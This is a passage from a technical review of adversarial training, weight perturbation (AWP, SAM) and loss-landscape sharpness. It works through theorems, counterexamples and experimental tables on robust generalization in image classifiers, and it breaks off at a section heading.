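If the limit on the weight perturbation is relative to the weight norm, $r=\gamma\|w\|$, then perturbing the weights separately for each example lowers the margin by $\gamma\|w\|\|x_i\|$, exactly as much as an input adversary with the limit $\epsilon_i=\gamma\|x_i\|$. Per-example weight perturbation is then adversarial training with a larger limit for longer inputs, and if all inputs have the same length, it is identical to adversarial training with a single limit. So in a linear classifier with a relative limit, perturbing the weights instead of the inputs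 makes almost no difference unless the examples also share the perturbation.

### Does adversarial training sharpen the weight landscape?

Yamada, Kanai and colleagues (2021) went further than Wu's assumption. In *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression*, they set out to prove that training on perturbed inputs sharpens the weight loss landscape, and that larger perturbations sharpen it more.

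Logistic regression is the linear classifier above with the loss $\log(1+e^{-\text{margin}})$. Write $z_i=y_ix_i$ for the input with its sign flipped when the label is −1, and $\hat w=w/\|w\|$ for the direction of the weights. Under an L2 attack the margin is $w\cdot z_i-\epsilon\|w\|$. Let $s_i$ now be the probability that the attacked model gives to the wrong label, which for this loss is the same as the slope $s_i$ defined earlier. The gradient of the adversarial loss on one example is

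$$-s_i\,(z_i-\epsilon\hat w),$$

and its Hessian is

$$s_i(1-s_i)(z_i-\epsilon\hat w)(z_i-\epsilon\hat w)^{\!\top}+s_i\,\frac{\epsilon}{\|w\|}\,(I-\hat w\hat w^{\!\top}).$$

Yamada and colleagues assume that training has brought the gradient to zero at each data point individually, with $z_i=\epsilon\hat w$. The first term of the Hessian then vanishes and every $s_i$ is ½. The rest of the Hessian has eigenvalue $\epsilon/(2\|w\|)$ in every direction perpendicular to $w$ and zero along $w$. For fixed $\|w\|$, sharpness grows in proportion to $\epsilon$.

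The assumption is far too strong because it makes every $z_i$ the same vector, with length exactly $\epsilon$. The attack then moves each input to the zero vector, where the model gives both labels a probability of 50% and does no better than a model with no weights. The theorem also compares sharpness at two values of $\epsilon$, but on a fixed dataset only one value can equal the length of the inputs, so the assumption can't hold for both.

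In their second theorem, which is about random noise, the gradient goes to zero because the loss itself does, and $s_i$ and the whole Hessian go to zero too. Yamada and colleagues conclude that adversarial noise sharpens the landscape much more than random noise does. But the loss can also go to zero in adversarial training. If some direction $\hat w$ separates the data with enough margin that $\hat w\cdot z_i>\epsilon$ for every example, growing the weights along $\hat w$ drives the adversarial loss and its curvature to zero. The contrast between the two theorems therefore comes at least partly from their different assumptions.

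One part of the proof holds without the assumption. The second term of the Hessian, which ordinary logistic regression lacks, is present at any nonzero $w$ and adds curvature in every direction perpendicular to $w$. The reason is geometric. An example of length 1 stays correctly classified under attack only if the cosine of the angle between $w$ and $z_i$ is above $\epsilon$. That allows angles up to 90° without an attack, 60° at $\epsilon=0.5$ and 26° at $\epsilon=0.9$, so a smaller rotation of the weights causes an error as $\epsilon$ grows. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, similarly prove that for linear classifiers with several classes, the set of weights that withstand every allowed attack can only shrink as $\epsilon$ grows.

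The total curvature also depends on how training changes $s_i$ and $\|w\|$, and these changes can counteract the extra term. Suppose 90% of examples have $z_i=(1,0)$ and 10% have $z_i=(-1,0)$, as they would if a tenth of the labels were wrong. The minimum is then at a finite $w$, where the average gradient is zero even though the gradients on individual examples are not.

| At the minimum | No attack | $\epsilon=0.5$ |
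|---|---|---|
| Length of $w$ | 2.20 | 1.63 |
| Curvature along $w$ | 0.090 | 0.064 |
| Curvature perpendicular to $w$ | 0 | 0.113 |
| Largest curvature × $\|w\|^2$ | 0.43 | 0.30 |

With a fixed radius, adversarial training makes this landscape sharper, raising the largest curvature from 0.090 to 0.113. With a radius proportional to $\|w\|$, it makes the landscape flatter, as the last row shows. The attack penalizes long weight vectors, so the weights shrink by about a quarter, and the allowed weight shift shrinks in proportion. Adversarial training therefore does not always sharpen the weight landscape, even in logistic regression.

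The landscape did become sharper in the experiments by Yamada and colleagues. They trained logistic regression to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found that the three largest eigenvalues grew almost linearly with $\epsilon$. They did not normalize the weights for this measurement, but they checked that $\|w\|$ changed little. The second term of the Hessian would produce roughly this growth if the average $s_i$ also stayed steady. Random noise of the same size sharpened the landscape much less.

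The same experiment gives little support to the idea that a sharper landscape widens the robust generalization gap. At an L2 limit of 1, the classifier got 99.49% of attacked training images and 99.62% of attacked test images right. With the largest per-pixel attack, 76.5/255, the figures were 95.40% and 96.64%. Yamada and colleagues emphasize that the absolute difference between training and test accuracy grew, but test accuracy was higher than training accuracy. They attribute this to early stopping based on accuracy under attack on the test data. The landscape had still become sharper without the kind of overfitting that Wu's argument is about.

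Yamada and colleagues got a clearer result from a deep network. They trained ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. They then plotted the adversarial loss while moving the weights in random directions, scaled to the size of the network's filters, and found that the loss rose more steeply in networks trained with a larger $\epsilon$. The table gives accuracy under attack in percent, and the gaps in percentage points.

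| $\epsilon$ | CIFAR-10, training | CIFAR-10, test | CIFAR-10 gap | SVHN gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.0 | 93.9 | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| 4/255 | 81.9 | 69.7 | 12.2 | 10.0 |
| 8/255 | 63.8 | 51.0 | 12.8 | 19.1 |
| 12/255 | 50.8 | 36.7 | 14.1 | 27.7 |
| 16/255 | 47.6 | 25.6 | 22.0 | 31.3 |

Sharpness and the gap rise together in these results, as expected from Wu's argument. However, each network was evaluated at the attack size used in its training, so a larger $\epsilon$ changed the loss function as well as the weights. A stronger attack could increase both the gap and the sharpness without either causing the other. Random directions also do not reveal the worst weight perturbation, which AWP trains against.

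### Jumps in the weight gradient

Liu and colleagues studied nonlinear models without assuming that training had reached a minimum. Let $K_{ww}$ limit how fast the weight gradient of the ordinary loss can change as the weights move, and let $K_{wx}$ limit how fast it can change as the input moves. For the adversarial loss $L_\epsilon$ they prove that

$$\|\nabla L_\epsilon(w_1)-\nabla L_\epsilon(w_2)\|\;\le\;K_{ww}\|w_1-w_2\|+2\epsilon K_{wx}.$$

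The last term remains even when $w_1$ and $w_2$ are almost the same. A tiny change in the weights can switch the worst input from one side of the allowed region to the other, and then the gradient jumps.

They illustrate this with a model that has a single weight $w$, the input $x=1$ and the loss $\log(1+e^{wx})$. The worst input is $1+\epsilon$ when $w$ is positive and $1-\epsilon$ when $w$ is negative. At $\epsilon=0.6$, the slope of the loss jumps from 0.2 just below $w=0$ to 0.8 just above it. At $\epsilon=1.2$, it jumps from −0.1 to 1.1, so the loss is lowest at $w=0$, where the model ignores its input. Liu and colleagues prove that a large enough $\epsilon$ has this effect on any linear classifier, and the point that Yamada's theorem assumes lies right at that threshold.

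The bound limits how abruptly the gradient can change. Liu and colleagues show that some models reach it, but a given network need not be sharp. *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2021) adds that the smoothness of the adversarial loss depends on the constraint placed on the attack. In logistic regression, for example, the penalty under an L2 limit is $\epsilon\|w\|$, which has a kink only where all the weights are zero. Under a limit on each pixel, the penalty is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, which has a kink wherever any single weight is zero.

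### Imitating input shifts with weight shifts

Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) take the opposite view in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, arguing that input and weight perturbations are nearly the same thing. They do so partly to explain why SAM, which never attacks the inputs, made networks somewhat more robust in their experiments. They start from a linear layer inside a network, which turns its input $x$ into $Wx$. Shifting the input by $d$ gives $Wx+Wd$, and shifting the weights by a matrix $V$ gives $Wx+Vx$. Both shifts add a term to the layer's output, so if the later layers tolerate small changes there, the network should tolerate both.

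For one example this is nearly exact. The weight shift

$$V=\frac{W d\,x^{\!\top}}{\|x\|^2}$$

gives $Vx=Wd$, so it has the same effect as the input shift, and its size is only $\|Wd\|/\|x\|$. The reverse does not always work. If a layer has more outputs than inputs, some weight shifts change its output in ways that no input shift can.

With several examples, one $V$ has to satisfy $Vx_i=Wd_i$ for all of them at once. Sometimes this is impossible. If $x_2=2x_1$, for instance, $V$ moves the second output exactly twice as far as the first, whereas an input attacker can move the two in opposite directions. Even when a solution exists, it may be huge. Let $W$ be the identity matrix, and take two similar inputs that the attacker shifts in opposite directions:

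$$x_1=(1,0),\quad d_1=(0,0.1),\qquad x_2=(1,0.1),\quad d_2=(0,-0.1).$$

The first condition fixes the first column of $V$ at $(0,0.1)$. The second column must then turn a difference of 0.1 between the inputs into a difference of −0.2 between the outputs, so

$$V=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0.1&-2\end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix has size 2.0, more than $W$ itself, although a $V$ of size 0.1 is enough to imitate either input shift alone.

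The obstacle is general. Since $\|Vx_1-Vx_2\|$ is at most $\|V\|\,\|x_1-x_2\|$, a small shared weight shift $V$ must change the outputs for similar inputs in almost the same way. In the example, a $V$ of size 0.1 can make the two output changes differ by at most 0.01, whereas the attacker's shifts make them differ by 0.2. So the similarity that Zhang and colleagues describe holds for each example separately but fails when the examples must share one weight shift.

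### Robust features

Zhang and colleagues support their view with theorems about a model that has one strong feature and many weak ones. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The strong feature $x_1$ equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise, and a small attack cannot flip its sign. Each of the $k$ weak features is a random number with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1. Together the weak features are highly informative about the label, but an attacker can weaken or reverse their correlation with it by shifting each one slightly.

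A linear classifier adds up the features with weights. By symmetry the best classifier weights the weak features equally, so one can set those weights to 1 and ask how large $w_1$, the weight on the strong feature, should be. Zhang and colleagues prove that accuracy under attack rises with $w_1$ until it reaches the value that adversarial training finds. For ordinary training and for adversarial training with $\epsilon<\eta$, the weights that maximise accuracy are

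$$w_1^{\text{ordinary}}=\frac{\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}{2\eta},\qquad w_1^{\text{adversarial}}=\frac{\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}{2(\eta-\epsilon)}.$$

The attack reduces the mean of each weak feature from $\eta$ to $\eta-\epsilon$, so the classifier relies more on the strong feature. The formula leaves out any effect of the attack on the strong feature. With $p=0.95$, $k=100$, $\eta=0.2$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the weight on the strong feature doubles from 7.36 to 14.72. Accuracy under attack rises from 94.1% to 96.0%, while accuracy without an attack falls from 99.2% to 98.5%.

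Zhang and colleagues also prove that SAM increases $w_1$. Their proof shifts only $w_1$, by at most $r$, and keeps the other weights at 1. Accuracy falls more slowly above the best $w_1$ than below it, so the value that best withstands a shift in either direction is slightly higher. They estimate the increase as a fraction $\frac23r^2$ of the original weight. The direction is right, but the estimate is too large because the proof replaces $e^{-w_1^2/2k}$ with $e^{-w_1^2}$. With the correct exponent, the fraction is $r^2/(3k)$, which is 200 times smaller for $k=100$.

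The objective and the proof also differ in a more important way. Zhang and colleagues write SAM's objective with the maximum over weight shifts inside the average over examples, so each example gets its own shift. The proof instead applies a single shift to the average accuracy. These are different problems, as the algebra for weight shifts showed, and both can be solved in this model.

With separate shifts, the adversary lowers $w_1$ for examples on which the strong feature is right and raises it for those on which the feature is wrong. Every margin falls by $r$, and the best weight becomes

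$$w_1^{\text{per-example}}=\frac{\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}{2(\eta-r/k)}.$$

This is the formula for adversarial training with $\epsilon=r/k$. The table compares the results for the same $p$, $k$ and $\eta$ as before.

| Perturbation during training | Best $w_1$ | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.36 | – |
| Inputs, $\epsilon=0.1$ | 14.72 | 100% |
| Separate shifts of $w_1$, $r=1$ | 7.75 | 5.3% |
| One shared shift of $w_1$, $r=1$ | 7.39 | 0.3% |

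At the same $r$, making all examples share one shift of $w_1$ removes most of the effect, because a single shift cannot hurt both the examples on which the strong feature is right and those on which it is wrong. Near the best weight, the increase in loss on one group almost cancels the decrease on the other, leaving only the small difference between shifting $w_1$ up and shifting it down.

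## Theories of what weight perturbation makes training prefer

Sharing a weight shift also matters outside the robust-features model. In theories of how training proceeds, the number of examples that share a shift affects which weights training reaches. Wu and colleagues instead justify AWP with a bound on the error rate on new data, and this number does not appear in the bound.

### The PAC-Bayes bound

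A PAC-Bayes bound limits the average error rate on new data of a model with random noise added to its weights. Wu and colleagues took theirs from Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*. Suppose the noise $u$ shifts every weight independently by a normally distributed amount with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $L(w)$ now be the error rate on the $n$ training examples and $L_{\text{new}}(w)$ the expected error rate on new ones. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the training examples,

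$$\mathbb{E}_u[L_{\text{new}}(w+u)]\;\le\;L(w)+\Big(\mathbb{E}_u[L(w+u)]-L(w)\Big)+4\sqrt{\frac1n\left(\frac{\|w\|^2}{2\sigma^2}+\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}\right)}.$$

The left side is the average error rate on new data over all noisy copies of the model. The large bracket is the expected sharpness, the average rise in training error that the noise causes. The square root reflects how far the trained weights are from a "prior" that does not depend on the training data, here a normal distribution centred on zero. This term grows with the length of the weight vector and shrinks with more noise or more data. But more noise usually raises the expected sharpness, so a low bound requires a short weight vector and a training error that rises little under noise.

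Neyshabur and colleagues concluded that sharpness alone cannot control generalization. When they trained networks on CIFAR-10, the smaller ones were less sharp with random labels than with correct ones, even though a network learns nothing about new images from random labels. Sharpness and weight length together separated the two cases, but the combination predicts generalization only moderately well. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) cites a study of more than 10,000 models in which combining weight length with expected or worst-case sharpness gave rank correlations of 0.360 and 0.398, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

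Wu and his co-authors apply the bound to adversarial training by counting an example as an error if any allowed input shift fools the model. This is valid because the theorem holds for any per-example loss between 0 and 1. They make the noise proportional to the weights, $\sigma=\alpha\|w\|$, which turns $\|w\|^2/2\sigma^2$ into the constant $1/(2\alpha^2)$. Only the training error and the expected sharpness can still vary. The average rise in error under noise is no higher than the worst rise, so they argue that AWP controls the bound by reducing the worst rise.

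Their paper prints the constant as $1/(2\alpha)$, and one of its formulas leaves $\ln(2n/\delta)$ outside the division by $n$. With 50,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, that formula's upper bound on the error rate would always be at least about 1,500%. These look like misprints, and the argument does not depend on them. A more serious problem is that $\sigma$ now depends on the trained weights, while the theorem requires a prior that does not. Proving the bound for a whole list of $\sigma$ values at once can fix this, though it adds a small term to the bound.

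Even with these repairs, the bound guarantees nothing for weight changes as small as AWP's. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so the noise vector is about 3,300 times as long as $\sigma$. With 50,000 training images, the square-root term falls below 1 only if $\sigma$ is at least 1.3% of $\|w\|$, which makes the noise about 42 times as long as the weight vector. AWP moves the weights by only around half a percent, and for noise of that length the bound on the error rate is above 8,000. More careful choices of noise and prior can give much better bounds. *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) mentions earlier work that reached informative bounds by optimizing the bound directly. But Wu's version offers only an analogy between noise tolerance and generalization.

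### Why the bound does not explain the results

Andriushchenko and Flammarion object that the theorem is about random noise, and that the step to worst-case shifts only weakens it. If $r$ is large enough to cover nearly all the noise, then at any fixed weights

$$\text{average loss under noise}\;\lesssim\;\text{worst loss, one shared } v\;\le\;\text{average worst loss, one } v_B \text{ per group}.$$

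So the guarantee is tightest for training with random noise, looser for a dataset-wide worst shift, and loosest for worst shifts over small groups. In their experiments without input attacks, only the small-group shifts clearly improved accuracy. In Wu's experiments, using random noise in place of AWP's worst-case shift also brought almost no gain in robustness.

These results do not contradict the theorem, because upper bounds on error rates need not be in the same order as the true error rates. But they show that the theorem cannot explain why worst-case perturbation works better than noise, or why small groups work better than large ones.

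Tsai and colleagues derived a different bound that directly concerns per-example weight maximisation, because the model faces the worst weight shift for each example, both in training and on new data. Their adversary perturbs the weights but not the inputs. When it perturbs a single layer, their upper limit on how far the margin can fall is proportional to the total size of the signals entering that layer, just as the fall in a linear classifier's margin was proportional to $\|x_i\|$.

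### The steepest direction or the total curvature

A modern network can usually fit its training data with many different sets of weights. Wen and colleagues prove which of these SAM moves towards when both $r$ and the learning rate are small. Full-batch SAM, which computes one shift from the whole dataset, moves towards minima where the Hessian's largest eigenvalue is small. SAM with a batch size of 1 moves towards minima where the Hessian's trace is small. At such minima, the largest eigenvalue determines shared sharpness and the trace determines per-example sharpness, but this alone doesn't imply the result, because SAM takes only a single gradient step to find its shift.

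They illustrate it with a loss that has four weights,

$$F_1\,x_3^2+F_2\,x_4^2,$$

where $F_1$ and $F_2$ depend on $x_1$ and $x_2$, and $F_1>F_2>0$. The loss is zero wherever $x_3=x_4=0$. These points form the floor of a valley, and moving along the floor by changing $x_1$ and $x_2$ changes only the steepness of the walls. The Hessian's nonzero eigenvalues there are $2F_1$ and $2F_2$, so its largest eigenvalue is smallest where $F_1$ is smallest, and its trace is smallest where $F_1+F_2$ is. With a batch size of 1, the two terms are the losses on two separate examples.

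Suppose that $F_1=2+x_1^2$ and $F_2=0.5+(1-x_1)^2$.

| Position on the valley floor | $F_1$ | $F_2$ | $F_1+F_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1=0$ | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| $x_1=0.5$ | 2.25 | 0.75 | 3 |
| $x_1=1$ | 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

Full-batch SAM drifts to $x_1=0$ and SAM with a batch size of 1 drifts to $x_1=0.5$, although the training loss is zero at both.

The drift comes from a small part of SAM's update. Let $g$ be the gradient scaled to length 1, so that SAM evaluates the gradient at $w+rg$. Expanding in powers of $r$ gives

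$$\nabla L(w+rg)\;\approx\;\nabla L(w)+r\,Hg+\frac{r^2}{2}\,\nabla\big(g^{\top}Hg\big),$$

where the last gradient treats $g$ as fixed. Near the valley floor, $\nabla L$ and $Hg$ point almost entirely across the valley, so only the last part moves the weights along it, towards places where the curvature in direction $g$ is lower. Because the shift always has length $r$, SAM keeps overshooting the floor. It overshoots most in the steepest direction, and eventually $g$ lines up with that direction. SAM then slides towards a smaller largest eigenvalue. With a batch size of 1, it does the same for one random example at a time. Each example's loss curves in only one direction, so over many steps SAM lowers the average of these curvatures, which is the trace of the full Hessian.

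The drift is slow, taking on the order of $1/(\eta r^2)$ steps, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. For $\eta=0.1$ and $r=0.05$, that is about 4,000 steps. Both theorems assume that the loss is smooth and that the minima form a smooth surface. The full-batch theorem also requires the largest eigenvalue to exceed the next one and $r$ to be much smaller than $\eta$. The batch-size-1 theorem requires a model with a single output that fits every example exactly. Neither theorem covers the batch sizes in between, including those that AWP uses, because the gradient of a mixed batch need not line up with any one direction of high curvature.

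The alignment is also weaker in practice than in the theory. Luo, Truong and colleagues (2025) found in *Explicit Eigenvalue Regularization Improves Sharpness-Aware Minimization* that SAM's shift in real networks often lines up poorly with the steepest direction. They built a variant of SAM that periodically estimates this direction and adds it to the shift.

The trace also helps explain why random noise has so little effect. Near a minimum, noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every weight raises the average loss by about $\frac{\sigma^2}{2}$ times the trace. A separate worst-case shift of length $r$ for each example raises it by $\frac{r^2}{2}$ times the trace, the same increase as noise with $\sigma=r$. In a network with 11 million weights, that noise is 3,300 times as long as the worst-case shift. Per-example maximisation therefore penalises the trace, as noise does, but with a far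 smaller disturbance. The comparison is rough, because the approximation behind it would fail for noise that long.

### Sparse solutions in diagonal networks

Andriushchenko and Flammarion looked for an explanation other than flatness, partly because some of the flatter networks they measured had higher test error. They analysed a diagonal linear network, which predicts a number $\beta\cdot x$ from $d$ input features but builds each coefficient from two weights, $\beta_j=w_{+,j}^2-w_{-,j}^2$. Their setting has far fewer training examples than features, so many choices of $\beta$ fit the data exactly. Only a few coefficients of the true rule are nonzero.

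The solution gradient descent finds depends on the size $\alpha$ of the initial weights. A large $\alpha$ leads to the solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, and a small $\alpha$ leads to the one with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients, which tends to be sparse. For example, if fitting the data requires $\beta_1+2\beta_2=2$, the smallest sum of squares is at $(0.4, 0.8)$ and the smallest absolute sum is at $(0, 1)$. If the true rule uses only the second feature, the sparse solution recovers it.

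Their theorem uses a version of SAM whose shift is $r$ times the gradient, without scaling it to a fixed length. Training with this version leads to the same solution as ordinary training from a smaller $\alpha$. For each coefficient $j$, the effective starting size is about $\alpha e^{-r\Delta_j}$, and typically

$$\sum_j\Delta_j\approx d\int_0^\infty L(w(s))\,ds\;\;\text{(per example)},\qquad \sum_j\Delta_j\approx \frac{d}{n}\int_0^\infty L(w(s))\,ds\;\;\text{(whole dataset)}.$$

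The integral adds up the training loss over the whole run, so slower training strengthens the effect. For the same integral, the exponent is $n$ times larger when each example has its own shift than when all examples share one. With 20 examples and an average exponent of 1 for separate shifts, the effective starting size falls to 37% of $\alpha$. For a shared shift, the exponent is 0.05 and the size falls only to 95% of $\alpha$.

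The factor $n$ comes from cancellation. The effect on each coefficient depends on the square of the gradient used for the shift. Separate shifts give the average of the squared per-example gradients, whereas a shared shift gives the square of the average gradient, which is about $n$ times smaller if the gradients are roughly unrelated. If the gradients all point the same way, nothing cancels and the advantage disappears, so the result holds only "typically".

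At an exact fit, every example's gradient is zero, so SAM does not shift the weights, whatever the group size. Training can therefore stop at the same solutions with any group size, and the group size affects which one it reaches only by changing the path it takes. The theorem assumes very small steps, a small $r$ and training that reaches zero loss. It shows that per-example perturbation favours sparse solutions, which generalize better here because the true rule is sparse. If the true rule used most of the features, the same preference could make generalization worse.

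### Gradient noise and group size

*Unveiling m-Sharpness Through the Structure of Stochastic Gradient Noise* covers the intermediate group sizes that the theorems by Wen and colleagues leave out. It also starts with the unnormalized method, in which a group $B$ of $m$ examples gets the shift $r\nabla L_B$, where $L_B$ is its average loss. For small $r$, the gradient at the shifted weights is

$$\nabla L_B(w+r\nabla L_B)\;\approx\;\nabla L_B+r\,H_B\nabla L_B\;=\;\nabla\Big(L_B+\frac r2\|\nabla L_B\|^2\Big).$$

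Training thus behaves as if the loss included a penalty on the squared length of each group's gradient. Averaged over random groups, this penalty is

$$\frac r2\|\nabla L\|^2+\frac{r}{2m}\operatorname{tr}V.$$

Here $V$ is the covariance matrix of the gradients on individual examples. Its trace is the average squared distance between an example's gradient and the gradient for the whole dataset.

Averaging over a larger group shrinks the noise penalty. The gradient on one example is the full gradient plus a deviation, and the deviations average to zero over the dataset. In a random group of $m$ examples they partly cancel, so their average has an expected squared length of $\operatorname{tr}V/m$, where $V$ is the covariance of the deviations. If the whole dataset determines the shift, the noise penalty vanishes, even when the weight update itself uses only a small batch.

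For a numerical example, take $r=0.1$, a full gradient of length 1 and $\operatorname{tr}V=100$.

| Examples sharing a shift | Penalty on the full gradient | Noise penalty | Upper limit on the penalty in normal SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 5 | 1.0 |
| 16 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 128 | 0.05 | 0.039 | 0.13 |
| Whole dataset | 0.05 | 0 | 0.10 |

At $m=1$ the noise penalty is 100 times the penalty on the full gradient, while at $m=128$ it is slightly smaller than that penalty.

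The last column applies to standard SAM, which scales its shift to length $r$, as AWP also does within each layer. The penalty is $r$ times the average length of the group gradients, rather than half the squared length. This average has no simple formula, but it lies between $\|\nabla L\|$ and $\sqrt{\|\nabla L\|^2+\operatorname{tr}V/m}$. Group size still matters, though less than in the unnormalized method. The paper proves that the penalty grows as groups shrink if the gradients follow a log-concave distribution, such as the normal distribution. Without that assumption, the leave-one-out argument used earlier for sharpness still shows that the penalty cannot fall as groups shrink.

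The paper connects this penalty to curvature to explain why it should improve accuracy on new data. For cross-entropy, $V$ is approximately equal to the Hessian near a minimum, so penalizing $\operatorname{tr}V$ also penalizes the Hessian's trace. In the logistic regression example with a tenth of the labels wrong, both equal exactly 0.090 when there is no attack. The approximation fails in the setting of Wen and colleagues, where the model fits every example exactly, so all the gradients and $V$ are zero but the Hessian is not. The noise theory is therefore more relevant to networks that still make errors on their training data. Adversarially trained networks often make such errors, as Wu's did when training stopped early.

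### Balancing the weights

Group size also affects how training divides a product between its factors. The earlier two-weight model $f(x)=abx$ had equally good solutions at $(1,1)$ and $(10,0.1)$, and gradient descent with very small steps kept $a^2-b^2$ constant. Li, Zhang and He (2024), in *Implicit Regularization of Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Scale-Invariant Problems*, prove that SAM instead reduces this imbalance in a class of models that includes this one. If $q$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the product $ab$, then for small $r$

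$$\frac{d}{dt}(a^2-b^2)\;\approx\;-\,\frac{2r|q|}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2}}\,(a^2-b^2).$$

When each group has its own shift, the average of $|q|$ over the groups replaces the $|q|$ of the whole batch, and it is at least as large. For example, suppose two examples have input 1 and targets 0.5 and 1.5. At $ab=1$ their slopes are 0.5 and −0.5, which cancel, so a shared shift stops balancing the weights. With separate shifts, the average of $|q|$ is 0.5, so the balancing continues. The result holds for any batch size and does not require the weights to be near a minimum.

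### Theories that include input attacks

In the theories of SAM above, changing $m$ changes the solution or how fast training approaches it, so shared and per-example weight maximisation are not interchangeable. In several of these models, the effect is weakest when the whole dataset shares one shift, whereas one would expect the opposite from Wu's emphasis on the loss over many examples. But all of these theories are about training on unperturbed inputs, and an attack can change the conclusions.

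The two-weight model shows one way this can happen. With a single example whose target is 1 and no attack, the slope $q$ is zero at $ab=1$. With an attack of size $\epsilon=0.1$, the minimum is still at $ab=1$, but the slope jumps there from −0.09 to 0.11. Gradient descent with a constant step size $\eta$ keeps crossing this kink, and each step multiplies $a^2-b^2$ by $1-\eta^2q^2$. The weights therefore continue to become slowly more balanced, and the landscape flatter, even though nothing perturbs the weights.

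*Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) proves a much stronger effect in a related model. The model has weights $x$ and $y$, predicts $y(x+z)$ from an input $z$, and is trained on one example whose input and target are both zero. Without an attack, and from a suitable starting point, gradient descent with step size $\eta$ ends at a minimum with sharpness close to $2/\eta$. With an input attack of size $c$, the final sharpness is of order $\eta+c^2$. For $\eta=0.01$ and $c=0.1$, the sharpness is nearly 200 without the attack and, up to a constant factor, 0.02 with it.

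Their experiments on CIFAR-10 showed a similar contrast in four types of network. Sharpness usually rose and then hovered around $2/\eta$ in ordinary training, whereas in adversarial training it rose and then tended to fall. Small random changes to the training data did not produce this fall, so changing inputs alone cannot explain it.

This seems to conflict with Wu's plots, in which the weight landscape grew sharper late in adversarial training. Differences between the experiments could explain the conflict. Feng and Paudice computed each gradient from the whole dataset and kept the learning rate constant, whereas the sharpening in Wu's runs followed a tenfold cut in the learning rate, which would raise the level $2/\eta$ tenfold.

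Feng and Paudice also held the attacked inputs fixed when they measured the networks' sharpness, and this choice can reverse the result. In the logistic regression example, the attack with $\epsilon=0.5$ raised the largest curvature from 0.090 to 0.113. All of the 0.113 comes from the attack adapting as the weights rotate. If the attacked inputs stay fixed, the largest curvature is 0.064, and adversarial training appears to have flattened the landscape.

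The noise theory's formula for the penalty on group gradients needs only a loss that is smooth near the current weights, so it can apply to adversarial losses away from their kinks. But the theory's link to curvature does not hold under attack in the same example, where $V$ is 0.21 along $w$ and zero perpendicular to it, while the Hessian is 0.064 along $w$ and 0.113 perpendicular to it. Each further perpendicular dimension adds 0.113 to the Hessian's trace and nothing to that of $V$. Giving smaller groups their own shifts would still penalize differences between the examples' gradients, but would not necessarily flatten the adversarial weight landscape. AWP departs further from the formula because it does not attack the inputs again after shifting the weights, so its update misses the curvature that comes from the attack adapting to the shifted weights.

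Input attacks also change which solution training reaches, even without weight perturbation. Feng and Paudice prove that for logistic regression on data that a linear classifier can separate under attack, gradient descent with any constant step size converges to the direction with the largest margin under attack. In one of their examples, the inputs $(0.5, 0.25)$ and $(0.5, 0.5)$ both have the label +1, and the attack may change each coordinate by 0.25. Ordinary training converges to the direction $(0.89, 0.45)$. Adversarial training converges to $(1, 0)$, which is 27° away and ignores the second coordinate, which the attacker can reduce to zero in the first input.

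*S2O* (2026) extends the PAC-Bayes approach to attacks. It bounds how much a weight perturbation can change the margin under attack, and accounts for the attack by replacing the input size $|x|$ with $|x|+\epsilon$. The resulting PAC-Bayes bound includes correlations between weights, which Wu's version ignores because it uses independent noise. Neither this bound nor the theorems by Feng and Paudice compare different group sizes, so they leave open whether small groups keep their advantage when the inputs are also attacked.

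## Measurements of the loss around trained weights

Measurements of trained networks support Wu's claim that flatter weight landscapes correlate with smaller robust generalization gaps. But networks that fit their training data less closely tend to have both flatter landscapes and smaller gaps, so this correlation does not establish whether flatness narrows the gap. The measurements also show that one small weight shift, shared by all examples, can raise the average loss sharply, but they do not show how many examples it harms.

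### Plotting a weight loss landscape

A plot can show only a thin slice of a loss landscape with millions of dimensions. Researchers pick a random direction $u$ in weight space, move the weights along it by different amounts $t$, and compute the average loss at each point. For the adversarial loss, Wu and colleagues plot

$$g(t)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\|d_i\|\le\epsilon}\ell(f_{w+tu}(x_i+d_i),y_i).$$

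Two networks that give identical outputs could look very different if $u$ is not rescaled, as the two-weight model showed. A filter is a small block of weights that the network slides across an image to detect one pattern. The usual remedy, filter normalization, rescales each filter's part of $u$ to the length of that filter, so at $t=0.1$ every filter moves by 10% of its length.

Computing the maximum in the formula requires a new attack at every value of $t$. Prabhu, Xu and colleagues (*Understanding Adversarial Robustness Through Loss Landscape Geometries*, 2019) and Fuxun Yu and colleagues (2018) instead attacked the original network once and reused the resulting images along the whole slice. The measured loss is then correct at $t=0$ but too low elsewhere, because those images are the worst cases for the original network.

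The error can be large even in the earlier model with one weight, where the loss is $\log(1+e^{wx})$, the input is 1 and $\epsilon=0.6$. At $w=-0.5$, the worst input is 0.4 and the loss is 0.60. If the weight moves to 0.5, the worst input becomes 1.6 and the loss rises to 1.17. Keeping the old input of 0.4 gives a loss of only 0.80, so the measured rise is 0.20 instead of 0.57. Wu and colleagues say this error is why the two earlier studies failed to link flatness to robust generalization.

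Their own slices looked nearly the same along ten random directions, which they took as evidence that the method is reliable. This shows that the curves are repeatable, but in 11 million dimensions, random slices would agree even if a few directions were extremely steep. Each random direction contains a little of every other direction, so the curve reflects average curvature, which a handful of steep directions hardly affects.

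### Flatness and the gap during training

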